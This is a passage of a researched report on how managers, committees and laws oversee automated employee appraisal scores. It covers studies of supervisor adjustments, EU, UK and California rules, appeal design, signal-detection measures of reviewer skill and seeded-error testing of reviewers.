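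Taken together, Amazon's notices to Gerald Bryson, who counted stock at its Staten Island warehouse, show that it faulted him both for errors and for working too slowly. In 2018, Amazon wrote him up for 22 errors among the thousands of items he had counted over three days, including a count of 19 products in a bin that held 20. He told Reuters that he then slowed down to get the count right. In December, Amazon faulted him for counting 295 items an hour when it expected 478. He sped up to 371 and got two more write-ups that month, and later more for errors. In January 2019, he counted nearly 8,000 items in four days and received praise.

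Together, the two notices suggest that the worker was trading off speed against accuracy in response to whichever measure had last got him into trouble. A manager who reviewed each notice separately would miss this, and would see a careless worker in the first notice and a slow one in the December notice.

Amazon told Reuters that these write-ups did not accurately reflect its current policies. In June 2021, the company said it had begun averaging time off task over a longer period before speaking to employees, but it did not say how long. This should reduce flags caused by one unusual shift. Amazon also said that less than a quarter of its feedback concerned "opportunities for improvement", and that most of this was about attendance. Reuters could not verify those figures without the full records.

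The company also acknowledged that some managers had disciplined workers they should have coached. Managers can therefore make a system harsher than the employer intended, so leniency alone does not explain how they use it.

### Supervisors who adjust measured results

Woods (2008), in *Subjective Adjustments to Objective Performance Measures*, studied a large internal audit organisation that recorded every adjustment supervisors made to scores under a bonus plan introduced in 2006. The plan gave each audit manager four scores from 1 to 5 and set out in advance the results needed for each score. For example, a manager who contributed two subjects to the organisation's audit plan got a 3 for planning, and one who contributed four got a 5. A supervisor could then raise or lower each score by one point if she thought it did not represent the manager's work.

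The 111 audit managers had 444 scores between them. Supervisors raised 128, lowered 10 and left 306 unchanged, so 93% of their changes were upward. These changes affected pay. One audit manager had a 3 on every measure, and the supervisor raised three of those scores to 4. The manager's average rose to 3.75, which brought a payment of $3,290, compared with a mean of $1,986.

Under the plan, supervisors' own appraisals depended partly on how well they developed their staff, so lowering an employee's score could look like admitting failure. Woods suggests that this may explain why supervisors almost never lowered scores.

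Many of the adjustments may still have been reasonable. Adjustments were more likely where surveyed supervisors and their bosses thought a measure was affected by outside events, left out part of the work, or was hard to verify. Supervisors raised about 43% of the scores for running audits, the most complex task, but only 16% of those for planning. However, adjustments were also more likely in divisions where people reported more favouritism, or reported that audit managers tried harder to impress their supervisors.

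These reasons explain little about any particular score. The study's statistical model correctly predicted whether a supervisor had raised a score 72% of the time, but guessing "not raised" every time would have been right 71% of the time. The survey answers on favouritism were averages for whole divisions, with only a handful of respondents in each, so they can't be used to identify which adjustments were favours.

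Before the new plan, supervisors gave each audit manager one overall rating, and most ratings were clustered at the favourable end. The new scores were much more spread out, even though nearly all the adjustments raised them. Starting from measured results may therefore reduce leniency, but the organisation changed several things at once, and a wider spread doesn't prove that the scores were more accurate.

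Supervisors can also adjust the process by choosing how much each measure counts. Woods cites a 2003 study by Ittner, Larcker and Meyer in which supervisors gave more weight to measures they could verify. Supervisors in the audit organisation likewise adjusted such measures less often, which suggests that both groups trusted figures they could check.

Managers may also use their judgement against people whose figures overstate their performance. *The role of subjectivity in mitigating incentive contracting risks*, based on 38 interviews with managers at different levels in four firms, found that the firms relied on subjective assessments especially to deal with people who responded to a measure in unanticipated ways. The insurance colleague who reaches 110% by rejecting every claim that needs a phone call would be one example. This suggests that managers sometimes look for missed cases, although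 interviews can't show how many they find.

Many jobs have no automatic score for a manager to override. Amsterdam Business School's *How important is subjectivity in evaluating employees* describes a survey of more than 500 front-line managers, who gave objective measures a weight of 25% and their own opinions 47%. A manager who combines a productivity figure with her own opinion may correct an error in the figure without anyone recording an override.

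### Committees that review the managers

Some employers have calibration committees, groups of senior managers who compare supervisors' ratings across teams and can change them. These committees review people's judgements rather than software scores, but an employer could use the same arrangement to check which managers clear too many flags.

*The Role of Calibration Committees in Subjective Performance Evaluation Systems* (Demeré, Sedatole and Woods, 2019) uses records from a large multinational company. Strategic Finance's *Employee Appraisals and the Calibration Process* describes how the company's calibration committees worked. Supervisors first rated their own staff. A committee of managers, generally one level above the supervisors, then agreed on what each rating meant and reviewed the ratings of everyone in the same bonus pool.

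The committees changed about 25% of the ratings. They lowered ratings more often than they raised them, and by larger amounts, the opposite of what the supervisors did in the audit organisation. One likely reason is that committee members did not have to work every day with the person whose rating they lowered. They could also see how each supervisor's ratings compared with other supervisors' ratings, and they tended to lower ratings given by generous supervisors and raise those given by strict ones.

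This made ratings more consistent between supervisors. But HR Dive reports that it also reduced the variation in ratings, which made it harder to identify high and low performers.

Making ratings more consistent can also make them less accurate. Suppose one team averages 92 and another 86, and a committee moves both averages to 89. If the teams are equally good and the gap came from one generous and one strict supervisor, the committee has removed an error. If the first team is 6 points better and the original ratings were right, the committee has made every rating wrong by 3 points. The committee needs evidence about the work to know which case it faces.

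In *How calibration committees can mitigate performance evaluation bias*, Grabner, Künneke and Moers (2020) followed 952 supervisors at a professional services firm from 2010 to 2012. The firm's committees had evidence including project ratings, overtime and hours charged to clients. Each supervisor presented her staff to the committee, which discussed them and set their final ratings. The supervisors then left the room, and the remaining members rated the supervisors themselves.

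Supervisors who showed signs of inflating their staff's ratings, such as having the committee cut the ratings they gave by more than it cut other supervisors', tended to receive lower ratings themselves. Those who distinguished more clearly between strong and weak staff were more likely to be promoted. This gives supervisors a self-interested reason to rate accurately, much as the payments for accuracy did in the typing experiment.

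The firm had no independent proof of which supervisors had inflated their ratings. If a supervisor correctly gives her team high ratings and the committee wrongly cuts them, her staff lose out and her own rating may suffer. A supervisor whose staff are about equally good may also look as if she can't tell them apart. Grabner and colleagues think a team is unlikely to stay that even, because staff at such firms come and go so often that most teams will have a mix of stronger and weaker staff.

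Applying this arrangement to automated scores could discourage justified corrections. The claims handler's manager might not enter the missing training hours if she expected a committee to count every upward change against her. The committee would need to consider her evidence as well as the direction of her changes. Its members may also have their own interests. Bol, de Aguiar and Lill (2019), in *Peer-Level Calibration of Performance Evaluation Ratings*, point to a conflict of incentives inherent in calibration. A supervisor who sits with her peers could easily argue for her own staff at the expense of theirs.

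### How often managers are right to change a score

Neither Amazon's records nor any of these field studies includes a comparison of managers' overrides with a reference assessment. The closest figure to an override rate comes from the audit organisation, where supervisors changed 138 of 444 scores (31%), but nobody independently assessed the same people to see which scores had been wrong.

Without that comparison, the rate at which supervisors changed scores is compatible with almost any effect on accuracy. Suppose 89 of the original scores, about 20%, were wrong, and that changing a wrong score always corrected it. If the 138 scores the supervisors changed included all 89 wrong ones and 49 correct ones, the number of wrong scores would have fallen from 89 to 49. If all 138 had been correct, it would have risen to 227.

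Even Amazon's override rate cannot be calculated, because the company has not published both the number of warnings its system generated and the number that managers stopped.

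## What the law requires of the reviewer and what the worker can contest

Amazon and its lawyer disagreed about how much say a supervisor had over an automatic dismissal. The supervisor's role matters legally in the European Union and the UK, where workers have stronger rights when nobody was properly involved in a decision about them. California will have similar rules from 2027.

Depending on the law, the reviewer must understand the score, look at other evidence, have the authority to change the result, or give the worker reasons. None of these laws requires an employer to show that its managers' reviews make scores more accurate.

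### Which rules apply in December 2026

| Rule | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Significant decisions made solely by automated means | In force since May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The same kind of decisions in the UK | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| Platform Work Directive (EU) | People who work through digital platforms | Due in national law by 2 December 2026; four of 27 countries met the deadline |
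| AI Act, high-risk rules (EU) | AI that evaluates workers | Duties start on 2 December 2027 |
| SB 947 (California) | Discipline and dismissal based on automated systems | Starts on 1 July 2027 |
| Privacy rules on automated decisions (California) | Significant decisions without human involvement, mainly at larger businesses | Duties start on 1 January 2027 |
| Warehouse quota laws (California and New York) | Workers at large warehouse employers | In force since 2022 and 2023 |

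If the claims handler works in the EU, her main protection is Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives her the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on her. Her employer can still make such a decision if it is necessary for her contract, if a law authorises it, or if she explicitly consents. When the employer relies on the contract or on consent, it has to let her obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision.

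The UK replaced this rule in February 2026, but the new one does not apply to earlier decisions (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). Employers there can now let software alone make most decisions if they offer similar safeguards. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, calls this a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards" (Inside Privacy, *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance and sets expectations*). Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, so they could affect an appraisal that draws on sick leave.

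The Platform Work Directive goes further, but it covers only people who work through companies such as Uber and Deliveroo. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reports that by late November 2026, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had written it into national law, while eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. Lithuania also met the deadline, according to a count by the news site EUobserver reported in 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). A European Commission spokesperson said that most countries had not yet notified the Commission of their measures, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026).

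The Commission can take governments to court for implementing a directive late. In 2025, according to Human Rights Watch, the EU's court fined Germany €34 million for delays with a directive on whistle-blowers. But a directive binds governments, so until Germany passes its own law, a courier in Berlin generally can't enforce it against a private platform and has to rely mostly on the GDPR.

The AI Act lists monitoring and evaluating workers' performance as a high-risk use. Article 14 requires developers to build such systems so that people can oversee them, and Article 26 sets duties for the employers that use them. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that summer deferred them to December 2027.

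Whether a law applies can also depend on the kind of software. The AI Act does not cover systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so it probably does not cover the insurance company's weighted formula. It does cover a language model that grades her files. The GDPR does not make this distinction. California's SB 947 covers scores from "data analytics" but excludes calculators and databases. The formula probably counts as analytics, though an employer might argue that it is only a calculator.

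### When human involvement is only symbolic

An employer could easily avoid Article 22 if any human click counted as human involvement. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal addressed this in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber's software had detected the suspicious patterns. The company said a trained specialist team in Kraków had then examined each case, and a lower court had accepted this as real human involvement.

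The appeal court held that Uber had not shown that its staff's part in the decisions was much more than purely symbolic. Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers in person before closing their accounts. The court therefore treated the decisions as solely automated, which entitled the drivers to information about how Uber had made them.

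The case depended on the quality of the review and on what Uber could prove about it. An employer that keeps no record of what its reviewers did could lose a case like this even if they worked carefully. The finding that a review was symbolic does not establish whether the fraud allegations were true, because a reviewer who approves everything will be right whenever the software is right.

In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the person who receives the score draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a decision may still count as automated if the manager making it nearly always follows the software.

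The ICO's draft guidance turns the idea into a list of conditions. In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, it expects the reviewer to:

- assess the decision at a point when she can affect the outcome
- have the ability to influence it
- have the discretion and authority to alter it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
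- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer should meet these requirements for every decision that seriously affects a worker. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. An employer can still use spot checks to estimate how often its scores are wrong. A warning letter that goes out automatically unless a manager cancels it would also be hard to defend if the manager never opened the case.

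In the draft's first workplace example, an algorithm predicts a factory worker's productivity and sets the pay rate for each shift. Nobody reviews the result, so the decision is solely automated. In the second, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The ICO treats this as meaningful involvement but doesn't say whether the manager checked that the clock was working or asked the employee about the late arrivals. A review can therefore meet the ICO's standard without catching a fault in the records.

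Employers tend to overestimate their own involvement in automated decisions. When the ICO examined automated recruitment tools, most employers believed that the tools only supported their decisions, but the evidence indicated that they were using the tools to make decisions without meaningful human involvement, according to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*. The problem may be less common among managers who know their staff, because recruiters deal with large numbers of strangers.

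The ICO's guidance on automated decisions is not yet final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO planned to publish the final version in the summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still listed the guidance as forthcoming. The ICO also has to write a code of practice that courts must take into account, but Mondaq does not expect the code to take effect until 2027.

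### Understanding the score

Most of the rules require the reviewer to have some knowledge of the system. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to enable overseers to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the employer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The Platform Work Directive has a similar rule for platforms. Under California's privacy rules, a person's involvement counts only if she knows how to interpret and use the output.

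The enacted text of SB 947, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), requires the employer to "direct a human to corroborate the decision" but doesn't require that person to know anything about the software. A personnel officer who has never seen the formula could therefore corroborate the decision. This gap matters because SB 947 is aimed more directly at discipline and dismissal than the other laws compared here.

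An employer can meet a training requirement by showing that every manager completed an hour-long course, but that is weak evidence that they will recognise a wrong score. In experiments, people missed many errors even with the rules in front of them. None of these laws sets a more useful test, such as whether the claims handler's manager can recalculate the 86.4 herself and knows that training hours should be subtracted from the available time.

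### Seeing other evidence

A reviewer who looks only at the data behind a score can check the calculation but can't find work that nobody recorded. The laws differ most on this point.

Under the ICO's draft, the reviewer should take into account the data and factors on which the decision was based. Read narrowly, that covers only what the software already used. European guidance on Article 22 is broader and calls for a thorough assessment of all the relevant data, including anything the affected person adds. Under California's privacy rules, the reviewer should likewise analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision.

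Under SB 947, an employer that relies primarily on a score to discipline or dismiss an employee must have a person corroborate it. That person can use either the data that went into the score or other supporting information, such as personnel files, peer reviews, interviews with witnesses or the employee's finished work. If the claims handler's manager used only the data behind the score, she would find 29 standard hours of work in the log and 35 available hours, which match the score. She would then corroborate it, even though it wrongly left out four hours of training.

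*Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), from the law firm CDF Labor Law, tells employers that a manager "will need to review" evaluations, files, work product, peer reviews and interviews. The enacted text requires less. It says that supporting information "may include" these items, so an employer could probably comply without consulting any of them. CDF's version is the better practice, although some of the listed evidence may not be independent. For example, a supervisor's evaluation adds little if she wrote it after looking at the same dashboard.

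By law, the employer may not use the output for the decision if the reviewer concludes that it is "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading". This rule would help the handler once the training comes to light, but the law doesn't require anyone to ask the worker what is missing. In the Uber case, the lack of a conversation counted against the company, so skipping that step is risky for a European employer.

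### Authority to change the result

European guidance, quoted in an ICO blog post on the GDPR's safeguards, says that someone with "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision" must carry out a review. An ICO post from 2019 added that reviewers must weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation and should not routinely apply it. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to enable an overseer to disregard, override or reverse the output.

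The Platform Work Directive gives reviewers the strongest protection. Platforms must give them the power to override automated decisions and may not dismiss or discipline them for using it. A person must also make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

SB 947 protects employees who use their rights under the law but doesn't expressly protect reviewers. If a reviewer rejects a score, the law bars the employer from using it to discipline the worker, even if more senior managers disagree with the reviewer. The employer could still dismiss the worker on other grounds.

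The law doesn't define what it means to rely "primarily" on a score, and much will depend on that. An employer might argue that the manager reached her own decision and treated the score as one factor among several, in which case it would not have to corroborate anything or notify the worker. The law makes that argument harder by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone has shown that the employer used an automated system for a disciplinary decision, the employer has to show either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

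The penalty is $500 per violation, and California's Labor Commissioner can also order other relief. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill in October 2025, saying its rules were too broad, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). SB 947 would be the first law of its kind in the United States, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney.

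### Giving reasons the worker can check

In February 2025, in a case about the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's highest court ruled that a person subject to an automated decision can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. A reason such as "your productivity was too low" falls short of this standard and gives a worker little help in checking whether the figure is right. A complex formula alone is also insufficient, but explaining how a change in the data would have changed the result may be enough.

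The insurance company could tell the handler in one sentence that her score would have reached 88 with about an hour and 17 minutes of recorded training. This is probably more useful to her than the formula alone, because she would know which missing record to look for.

The Platform Work Directive requires a platform that restricts, suspends or closes an account to give a written statement of reasons by the day the decision takes effect. SB 947 requires less. An employer that relied primarily on an automated system for a decision must send a separate notice in plain language. The notice must state that the system was the primary basis, that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, whom the employee can contact, and that the employer may not retaliate. The employer doesn't have to disclose which measure was too low, what the reviewer looked at or how long the review took.

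In the best-known American case about scores that workers couldn't check, Houston's school district rated teachers with a value-added model run by SAS, a private software company, and used the scores in decisions about their jobs. SAS treated its software and source code as trade secrets. Teachers and their union sued, and an expert they hired could not reproduce the scores.

The district acknowledged that mistakes could occur, but it did not verify the scores itself. It told teachers that it could not promptly correct one person's result, because changing one teacher's data would mean rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which would cost money and might change everyone else's scores. Even a principal who finds an error in such a system can't make a process adjustment.

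In May 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' main claim to go to trial. The US Constitution requires a fair procedure before the government takes away a protected job, and he found that the teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. He rejected their argument that the model was too irrational for the district to use at all. The district settled later that year, agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify, and paid the union's legal costs.

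The judge did not rule that any teacher's score was wrong, and a trial might have ended differently. The constitutional argument also works only against public employers, so the claims handler could not use it against an insurance company. But the case shows why a reviewer's access to the software matters as well as the worker's. If neither can recalculate a score, the review can only confirm that the vendor produced it.

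### What data an appeal needs

To contest her score of 86.4, the claims handler needs the number of claims of each type, the standard times, her available hours and the absences used to calculate them, the weights and the threshold. With these she can repeat the calculation. For the quality figure, she needs to know which files the checker marked and why. She needs the detailed log for the week as well as the totals.

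Under the GDPR, a worker can ask for a copy of her personal data, which should cover most of the data used to appraise her. SB 947 gives her only "a meaningful, objective description" of the data the system used about her. An earlier version of the bill would have given workers a copy of their most recent 12 months of data and let them sue for damages themselves, but the legislature removed both provisions. A description such as "claims closed, hours available and quality checks" might satisfy the final text, but the worker could not tell from it whether any of the numbers were wrong.

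The warehouse laws are narrower but give workers more of the actual figures. California and New York both require large warehouse employers to describe their quotas to workers in writing, and ban quotas that would prevent people from taking their breaks or using the toilet. In California, a worker who believes a quota has broken this ban can request 90 days of her own work-speed data. New York's law also lets workers request combined speed data for similar workers at the same site, which could help a worker show that everyone slowed down in the same week.

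Employers may dispute whether they have a quota at all. In 2024, California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon about $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon argued that it did not use fixed quotas because it compared workers with their peers. The Commissioner replied that the law was meant to prevent exactly this kind of system. If peer comparisons were exempt, workers would not know in advance how fast they had to work.

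A worker's right to data is of little use once the employer has deleted the data. Article 26 of the AI Act will require employers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless data protection law provides otherwise. California's anti-discrimination rules on automated systems, in effect since October 2025, require employers to keep the systems' data for four years. Both periods are much longer than the 31 days of retention that Amazon failed to justify to France's highest administrative court. An employer that operates in both the EU and California will need to decide which records an appeal requires and why.

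### Who should hear an appeal

The laws cover the qualifications of the person who hears an appeal in more detail than that person's independence. The Platform Work Directive gives workers access to a contact person with the competence and authority to discuss a decision. Workers also have the right to have the platform review the decision, and the platform must send a precise written reply within two weeks. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* quotes the Commission describing this as access to human review of significant decisions. California's privacy rules will let a business refuse a worker's request to opt out of an automated decision if it offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. SB 947 gives the worker someone to contact but no right to an appeal.

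The handler's manager knows the work and may remember the training sessions, so she should hear the first complaint. She is a poor choice to hear a second complaint, because she is likely to reach the same conclusion again and may have a stake in the result.

A manager from another team who does the same kind of work could hear the appeal instead. She should read the records and the worker's account before she sees the score or the first manager's conclusion. If the worker claims that the formula itself is wrong, as in the Washington schools, she would need help from an analyst who did not write it. For a dismissal, the employer could add a panel member chosen by the workers. That might make people more willing to appeal, but it would take more time and would not by itself make the panel better at judging claims files.

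The company should keep its detailed logs until the deadline for appeals has passed. Where possible, an appeal should also suspend the consequences of the appraisal, since a lost job is much harder to restore than a lost bonus.

### How to read a reversal rate

The share of appeals that succeed doesn't show how many scores are wrong, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of those scored. An employer therefore can't conclude from a 5% success rate that its scores are reliable, nor can a union conclude from an 80% rate that most scores are wrong. The laws compared here don't require employers to publish these rates, so the figures that do appear may come from whichever side they favour.

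In the earlier example of a company with 1,000 workers, 47.5 of the 87.5 flags are wrong. The table shows what happens if 60% of the wrongly flagged workers and 20% of the correctly flagged ones appeal. It compares a perfect appeal panel with one that reverses 44% of wrong flags and 10% of correct ones, the rates at which the experts in the teaching-video study disagreed with AI ratings.

| | Wrong flags | Correct flags | Total |
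|---|---|---|---|
| All flags | 47.5 | 40 | 87.5 |
| Appealed | 28.5 | 8 | 36.5 |
| Reversed by the perfect panel | 28.5 | 0 | 28.5 |
| Reversed by the weaker panel | 12.5 | 0.8 | 13.3 |

The perfect panel reverses 78% of appeals and the weaker one 37%, although both review the same software, and 54% of its flags are wrong in each case. A low reversal rate can therefore mean that the scores are good or that the panel is bad at finding errors. Even the perfect panel leaves 19 wrong flags in place, because those workers never appealed.

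How many wrong flags are corrected depends on who appeals as well as on how the panel decides. If workers fear retaliation, perhaps only a tenth of those wrongly flagged will appeal, and no one who was correctly flagged. A perfect panel would then overturn every flag it reviewed, but it would review fewer than five and leave about 43 wrong flags uncorrected. If the company made appeals easier and more correctly flagged workers also appealed, the reversal rate would fall even though the panel was finding more errors.

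Appeals also don't reveal missed cases. An employer that learns about errors only from appeals will gradually correct the faults that lower scores and leave those that raise them.

The reasons for reversals are more informative than the reversal rate. If most successful appeals involve unrecorded training, the company knows to add a training field to its timesheet. The panel therefore has to record, for each reversal, which input was wrong, what evidence showed it and how much the score changed.

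### Whether employees are satisfied with the appraisal

Employees care who makes the decision. In three experiments by Pan and colleagues, full-time employees in the United States read about an AI-based appraisal and rated how satisfied they would be with it. In two of the experiments, people were less satisfied when the AI had more power over the decision, although the effect was small in the first. In the third, giving employees more power over the process raised satisfaction by almost 0.9 points on a seven-point scale.

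Results were similar in the survey of 321 people who had been through such appraisals. Satisfaction was lower where the AI had more power and higher where employees had more. Finding the AI complex and hard to understand was much more strongly associated with low satisfaction than either of these factors. This gives employers their own reason to provide the explanations the law requires.

Pan and colleagues recommend leaving the final decision to a human supervisor. That may well make employees feel better about their appraisals, but the study did not compare any rating with the employee's actual performance. Employees might be just as satisfied with a supervisor who signs every score without reading it as with one who checks the records, as long as they can't tell the difference.

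People were also more satisfied with an AI that seemed more human, and the researchers suggest features such as a friendly voice. A friendly voice would not make the handler's score of 86.4 more accurate. It could make the error harder to find, because a worker who is content with a wrong score has less reason to appeal.

A stronger argument for giving employees a say is that a worker who can comment on her score before it takes effect may mention the missing training hours, which would improve both her satisfaction and the score's accuracy. But the study's measure of employee power was broader and included having a choice in how the appraisal worked. Letting workers choose between an AI and a human rater might please them but also encourage them to pick the more lenient one.

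Employers can also learn little from the survey about the people most likely to contest a result, because about 91% of respondents agreed that their appraisal had been rather positive compared with their colleagues' or their own usual results. In the first experiment, the researchers assigned good and bad results, and which one participants received did not significantly change the effect of the AI's power. But those participants were reading about an imaginary appraisal that had no bearing on their jobs.

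## Testing whether a company's own oversight works

An employer can comply with the law and have contented staff even if its managers' reviews don't make its scores more accurate. It has to test the reviews to find out whether they do. The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of flags that managers overturn, but the employer can't tell from that rate alone whether the reviews help.

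### Two managers with the same override rate

In the example of the company with 1,000 workers, about 88 flags are raised, of which on average 47.5 are wrong and 40 are correct. A careful manager overturns 70% of the wrong flags and 30% of the correct ones, while a careless manager overturns 52% of all flags, whether or not they are correct.

| | Careful manager | Careless manager |
|---|---|---|
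| Wrong flags removed | 33 | 25 |
| Correct flags removed | 12 | 21 |
| Override rate | 52% | 52% |
| Errors left among the flagged workers | 26 | 44 |

The override rate can also change while the manager's skill stays the same. If 200 of the 1,000 workers were below the standard, the same software would raise 160 correct flags and 40 wrong ones. The careful manager would then overturn 38% of the flags instead of 52%. Her overrides would also increase the number of errors from 40 to 60, because she would remove 28 wrong flags and 48 correct ones.

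A low override rate is just as hard to interpret. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) cites an external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may have caught every mistake of a system that was right 95% of the time, or they may have barely checked its recommendations. Staff may also lack a real choice. In Poland's job centres, advisers could override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories. But they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

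### Ability and readiness to intervene

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose studying oversight with signal detection theory, a method for analysing how people make decisions on uncertain evidence. The method separates a person's sensitivity (how well they can tell wrong outputs from right ones) from their response bias (how readily they report an error from the same evidence).

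In an appraisal, the evidence might be a gap in the event log or a training session in the calendar. Wrong flags usually come with more such signs than correct ones, but the two overlap, since a worker who really is slow can have a gap in his log too. The manager overturns a flag when the signs are strong enough to pass her personal threshold. If the strength of the signs follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of flag, two formulas describe her decisions:

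*d′* = *z*(share of wrong flags overturned) − *z*(share of correct flags overturned)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(share of wrong flags overturned) + *z*(share of correct flags overturned)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.524 and 30% becomes −0.524. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. The threshold, *c*, is 0 when it lies halfway between the two curves and negative when the manager overturns flags more readily.

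For the careful manager, *d′* is 0.524 + 0.524, or 1.05. Given one wrong flag and one correct flag, she would pick out the wrong one about 77% of the time. The careless manager has a *d′* of 0, so he would pick it out half the time. The two managers' thresholds are almost the same. The table adds a reluctant manager, who is as good as the careful one at telling flags apart but wants stronger evidence before she acts.

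| Manager | Wrong flags overturned | Correct flags overturned | Override rate | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 70% | 30% | 52% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Careless | 52% | 52% | 52% | 0 | −0.05 |
| Reluctant | 51% | 15% | 35% | 1.05 | 0.5 |

The reluctant manager removes 24 wrong flags and the careless one removes 25, but she removes only 6 correct flags, compared with his 21. An employer that counted only the wrong flags each manager caught would rate them almost equally. The experts in the teaching-video study, with rates of 44% and 10%, had a *d′* of 1.13 and a *c* of 0.72. Judged by *d′*, they were slightly more able than the careful manager, even though they caught far fewer errors.

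A manager with a low *d′* needs better records, more time or more knowledge of the work. One with a high *d′* and a badly placed threshold may only need to know how often the software's flags are wrong. The more often they are correct, the more evidence she should require before overturning one.

Changes to the software can also move the threshold without anyone noticing. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that tests of accuracy and agreement with an AI can miss such a shift, and finds that expertise in the subject does not protect people from it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) predicts that a longer account of how an AI reached its answer will make an overseer reject more of the AI's work, including correct work, without necessarily changing the overseer's ability to spot errors. The overseers in that paper are language models, so it is unknown whether managers would react the same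 way.

To calculate either measure, the employer has to know which flags were wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that the true outcome is difficult or even impossible to identify for many decisions, which makes automation bias hard to prove. An employer can get round this with seeded errors, which are errors it inserts on purpose.

### Seeded errors

To seed an error, the company might delete four hours of training from an old timesheet but leave the sessions in the calendar, or count a day of approved leave as working time. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) has an example that would make a good test. An algorithm flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer because he clocked in later than his colleagues, but a reviewer notices that he had a dentist appointment that day.

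The test must mix altered cases with unaltered ones, because a manager who overturned everything would find every seeded error. Gaube and colleagues make a related distinction between detecting errors and synergy, a more demanding goal in which the person also leaves good outputs alone and so adds fewer errors.

Airports already test their luggage screeners this way. Threat Image Projection, which the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends as a model, inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether she found them. It also helps keep screeners alert, because real threats are rare.

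If a full review takes 50 minutes, each manager would need about 33 hours to review 20 altered and 20 unaltered cases. That is less than 40 minutes a week over a year, but somebody also has to prepare the cases and check that each one contains only the intended error.

Twenty errors are too few to judge one manager. If she catches 14 of them, her catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 88%. The careless manager, who overturns 52% of all cases, would catch 14 or more about one time in 12. If the first manager also wrongly overturns 6 of the 20 unaltered cases, her *d′* is 1.05, with a range of roughly 0.2 to 1.9.

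With 70 catches out of 100, the range for the catch rate would narrow to 60–79%. A company with 50 managers could get 1,000 results by giving each manager 20 errors, which would make its overall catch rate accurate to within about 3 points if the results are independent. Seeded errors are therefore much better for judging the company's review process than for ranking its managers.

The test's main weakness is that it covers only the errors somebody thought to plant. It also leaves out the conversation with the worker, which is how the claims handler's manager learned about the training. A manager has no reason to be lenient towards an invented worker, or one from another office. A good result therefore shows that she can find an error in the records, but she might still clear a correct flag on someone in her own team.

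### Feeling in control, being active and finding the defect

Instead of planting errors, employers could ask managers how confident they are or check how many records they opened. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such signs match what people find. The researchers asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to complete six short tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made an automatic check fail in two others, and had a silent defect that passed the check in the remaining two. The participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

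They resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5, and few of them had been idle.

| How far people got with the silent defects | Cases |
|---|---|
| All cases | 71 |
| Did more than run the compulsory check | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
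| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People who skipped some of these steps resolved the other two of the 28. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and the defective code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the defect, because the total should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not. Likewise, a manager who repeats the claims handler's calculation and gets 82.9% again has checked only the arithmetic, which can't reveal the missing training.

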